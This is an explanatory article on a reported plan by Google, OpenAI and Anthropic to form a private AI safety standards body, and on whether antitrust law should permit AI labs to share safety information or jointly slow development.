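Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body on 14 July, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted to set up their AI safety organization with the government. The White House considered a joint public-private body and drafted an order, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese-language summary of reporting by The Information.

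They now plan to go ahead without government oversight. The Information reported in September that they hoped to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA, by the end of the year or early in 2027. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting accidents and decide who is qualified to audit a lab. The founders hadn't decided whether it would also test models itself, which a government centre already does. They had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, about running it.

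None of SAFA's reported functions would limit the pace of development. The tests could slow a company down as a side effect if passing them took months, but a company with plenty of staff could train its next model while it waited.

SAFA would also lack a legal advantage that FINRA has. A government agency supervises FINRA and approves its rules, and courts have sometimes held that such supervision takes the place of antitrust law. A private body run by three competitors couldn't make that argument. The research act offers some protection to organisations that set standards, but only if they follow open and balanced procedures, and it protects the organisation rather than the companies that take part.

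Membership will probably be the hardest question. Meta and many developers of open-weight models aren't expected to face SAFA's first evaluations, but its standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that SAFA will become a barrier to entry. If customers or governments required its approval, three companies would have a large say in what their competitors had to do to sell their models.

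### Should the law change?

People who want clearer rules argue mainly that uncertainty discourages legal cooperation. A company can avoid a possible lawsuit by not calling its rival, but the public bears most of the risk if they don't talk. Felstead suggests that Congress exempt sharing information about the dangers of frontier models from competition law, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015. Felstead also suggests allowing pauses under the research act if they are tied to a specific danger, limited in time and open to review.

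Congress has taken up only the idea of sharing information. In July Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would let AI companies exchange information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. By September it was part of the annual defence bill, Claims Journal reported, citing a person familiar with the matter. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December.

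The Banks and Schiff bill would help a safety club, but as described it covers exchanges of information and wouldn't protect an agreement to slow down. Even Felstead's exception for pauses might be too narrow. A pause that starts when a model fails a test and ends when somebody fixes the problem is quite different from the common rule in Gan's model, under which labs go slowly for more than five years regardless of test results.

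#### The case against an exemption

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said he was "deeply suspicious" of the requests. He objected that the same companies were asking for regulation that would make it harder for others to enter the market, and for permission to coordinate once that regulation was in place. His opposition is significant because he isn't against all cooperation. Felstead points out that he dissented when the agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation in 2024.

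Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called the proposals "a cartel by another name". Cohere competes with the three labs and might have to follow rules they wrote, which gives him an interest in the outcome but also a reason to notice the danger. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse", though it also suggests how the companies could hold safety talks in the meantime.

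In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. If every company slows by the same amount, the leader keeps its lead and can spend less to defend it.

This objection applies much more to an agreement about pace than to an intellectual property club, because a club requires the leader to give its rivals the findings that put it ahead. A company that wanted a slowdown only to protect its position would ask for a common limit on pace and refuse to share. Regulators could therefore use willingness to share as a rough test of companies' motives, but the test wouldn't protect customers. For example, car makers with nothing to gain from being first were happy to share their patents,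 and the public waited longer for cleaner air.

Outsiders can't easily tell from a club's actions whether its members are cautious or greedy. In the two-firm example from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, firms that cut their research together earned about 7% more than they did as rivals, even though there was no danger to avoid. Companies that wanted to save money could therefore sign the same agreement as companies that feared a catastrophe, and give the same reasons for it.

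#### Guidance without an exemption

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts how the law should treat AI companies that agreed to slow down for safety. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Several suggested business review letters. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

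Another expert cited the engineers' case and objected to letting the agencies weigh competition against safety at all, because companies could then ask them to excuse agreements between rivals in the name of jobs, the climate or any other popular cause. This expert still preferred guidance to an exemption, since an agency can correct guidance more easily than Congress can correct a law.

Guidance from the US antitrust agencies would probably be enough for companies that want to share safety research. It could offer little protection to companies that agree to slow down, because the agencies can promise not to sue but can't change what the Sherman Act prohibits, and customers could still sue. The guidance wouldn't bind the European Commission either.

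One of the Chamber's experts proposed regulating AI directly instead. AI companies that slow down because a law requires it don't break antitrust law, and elected politicians rather than the companies would decide how much slowing is worth its drawbacks. Amodei has moved some way in this direction. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out principles for AI legislation alongside steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily. But the law that would best protect a slowdown from antitrust suits is also the hardest to pass. The president opposes restrictions on AI, and congressional leaders doubted in September that they could pass any AI bill by the end of the year.
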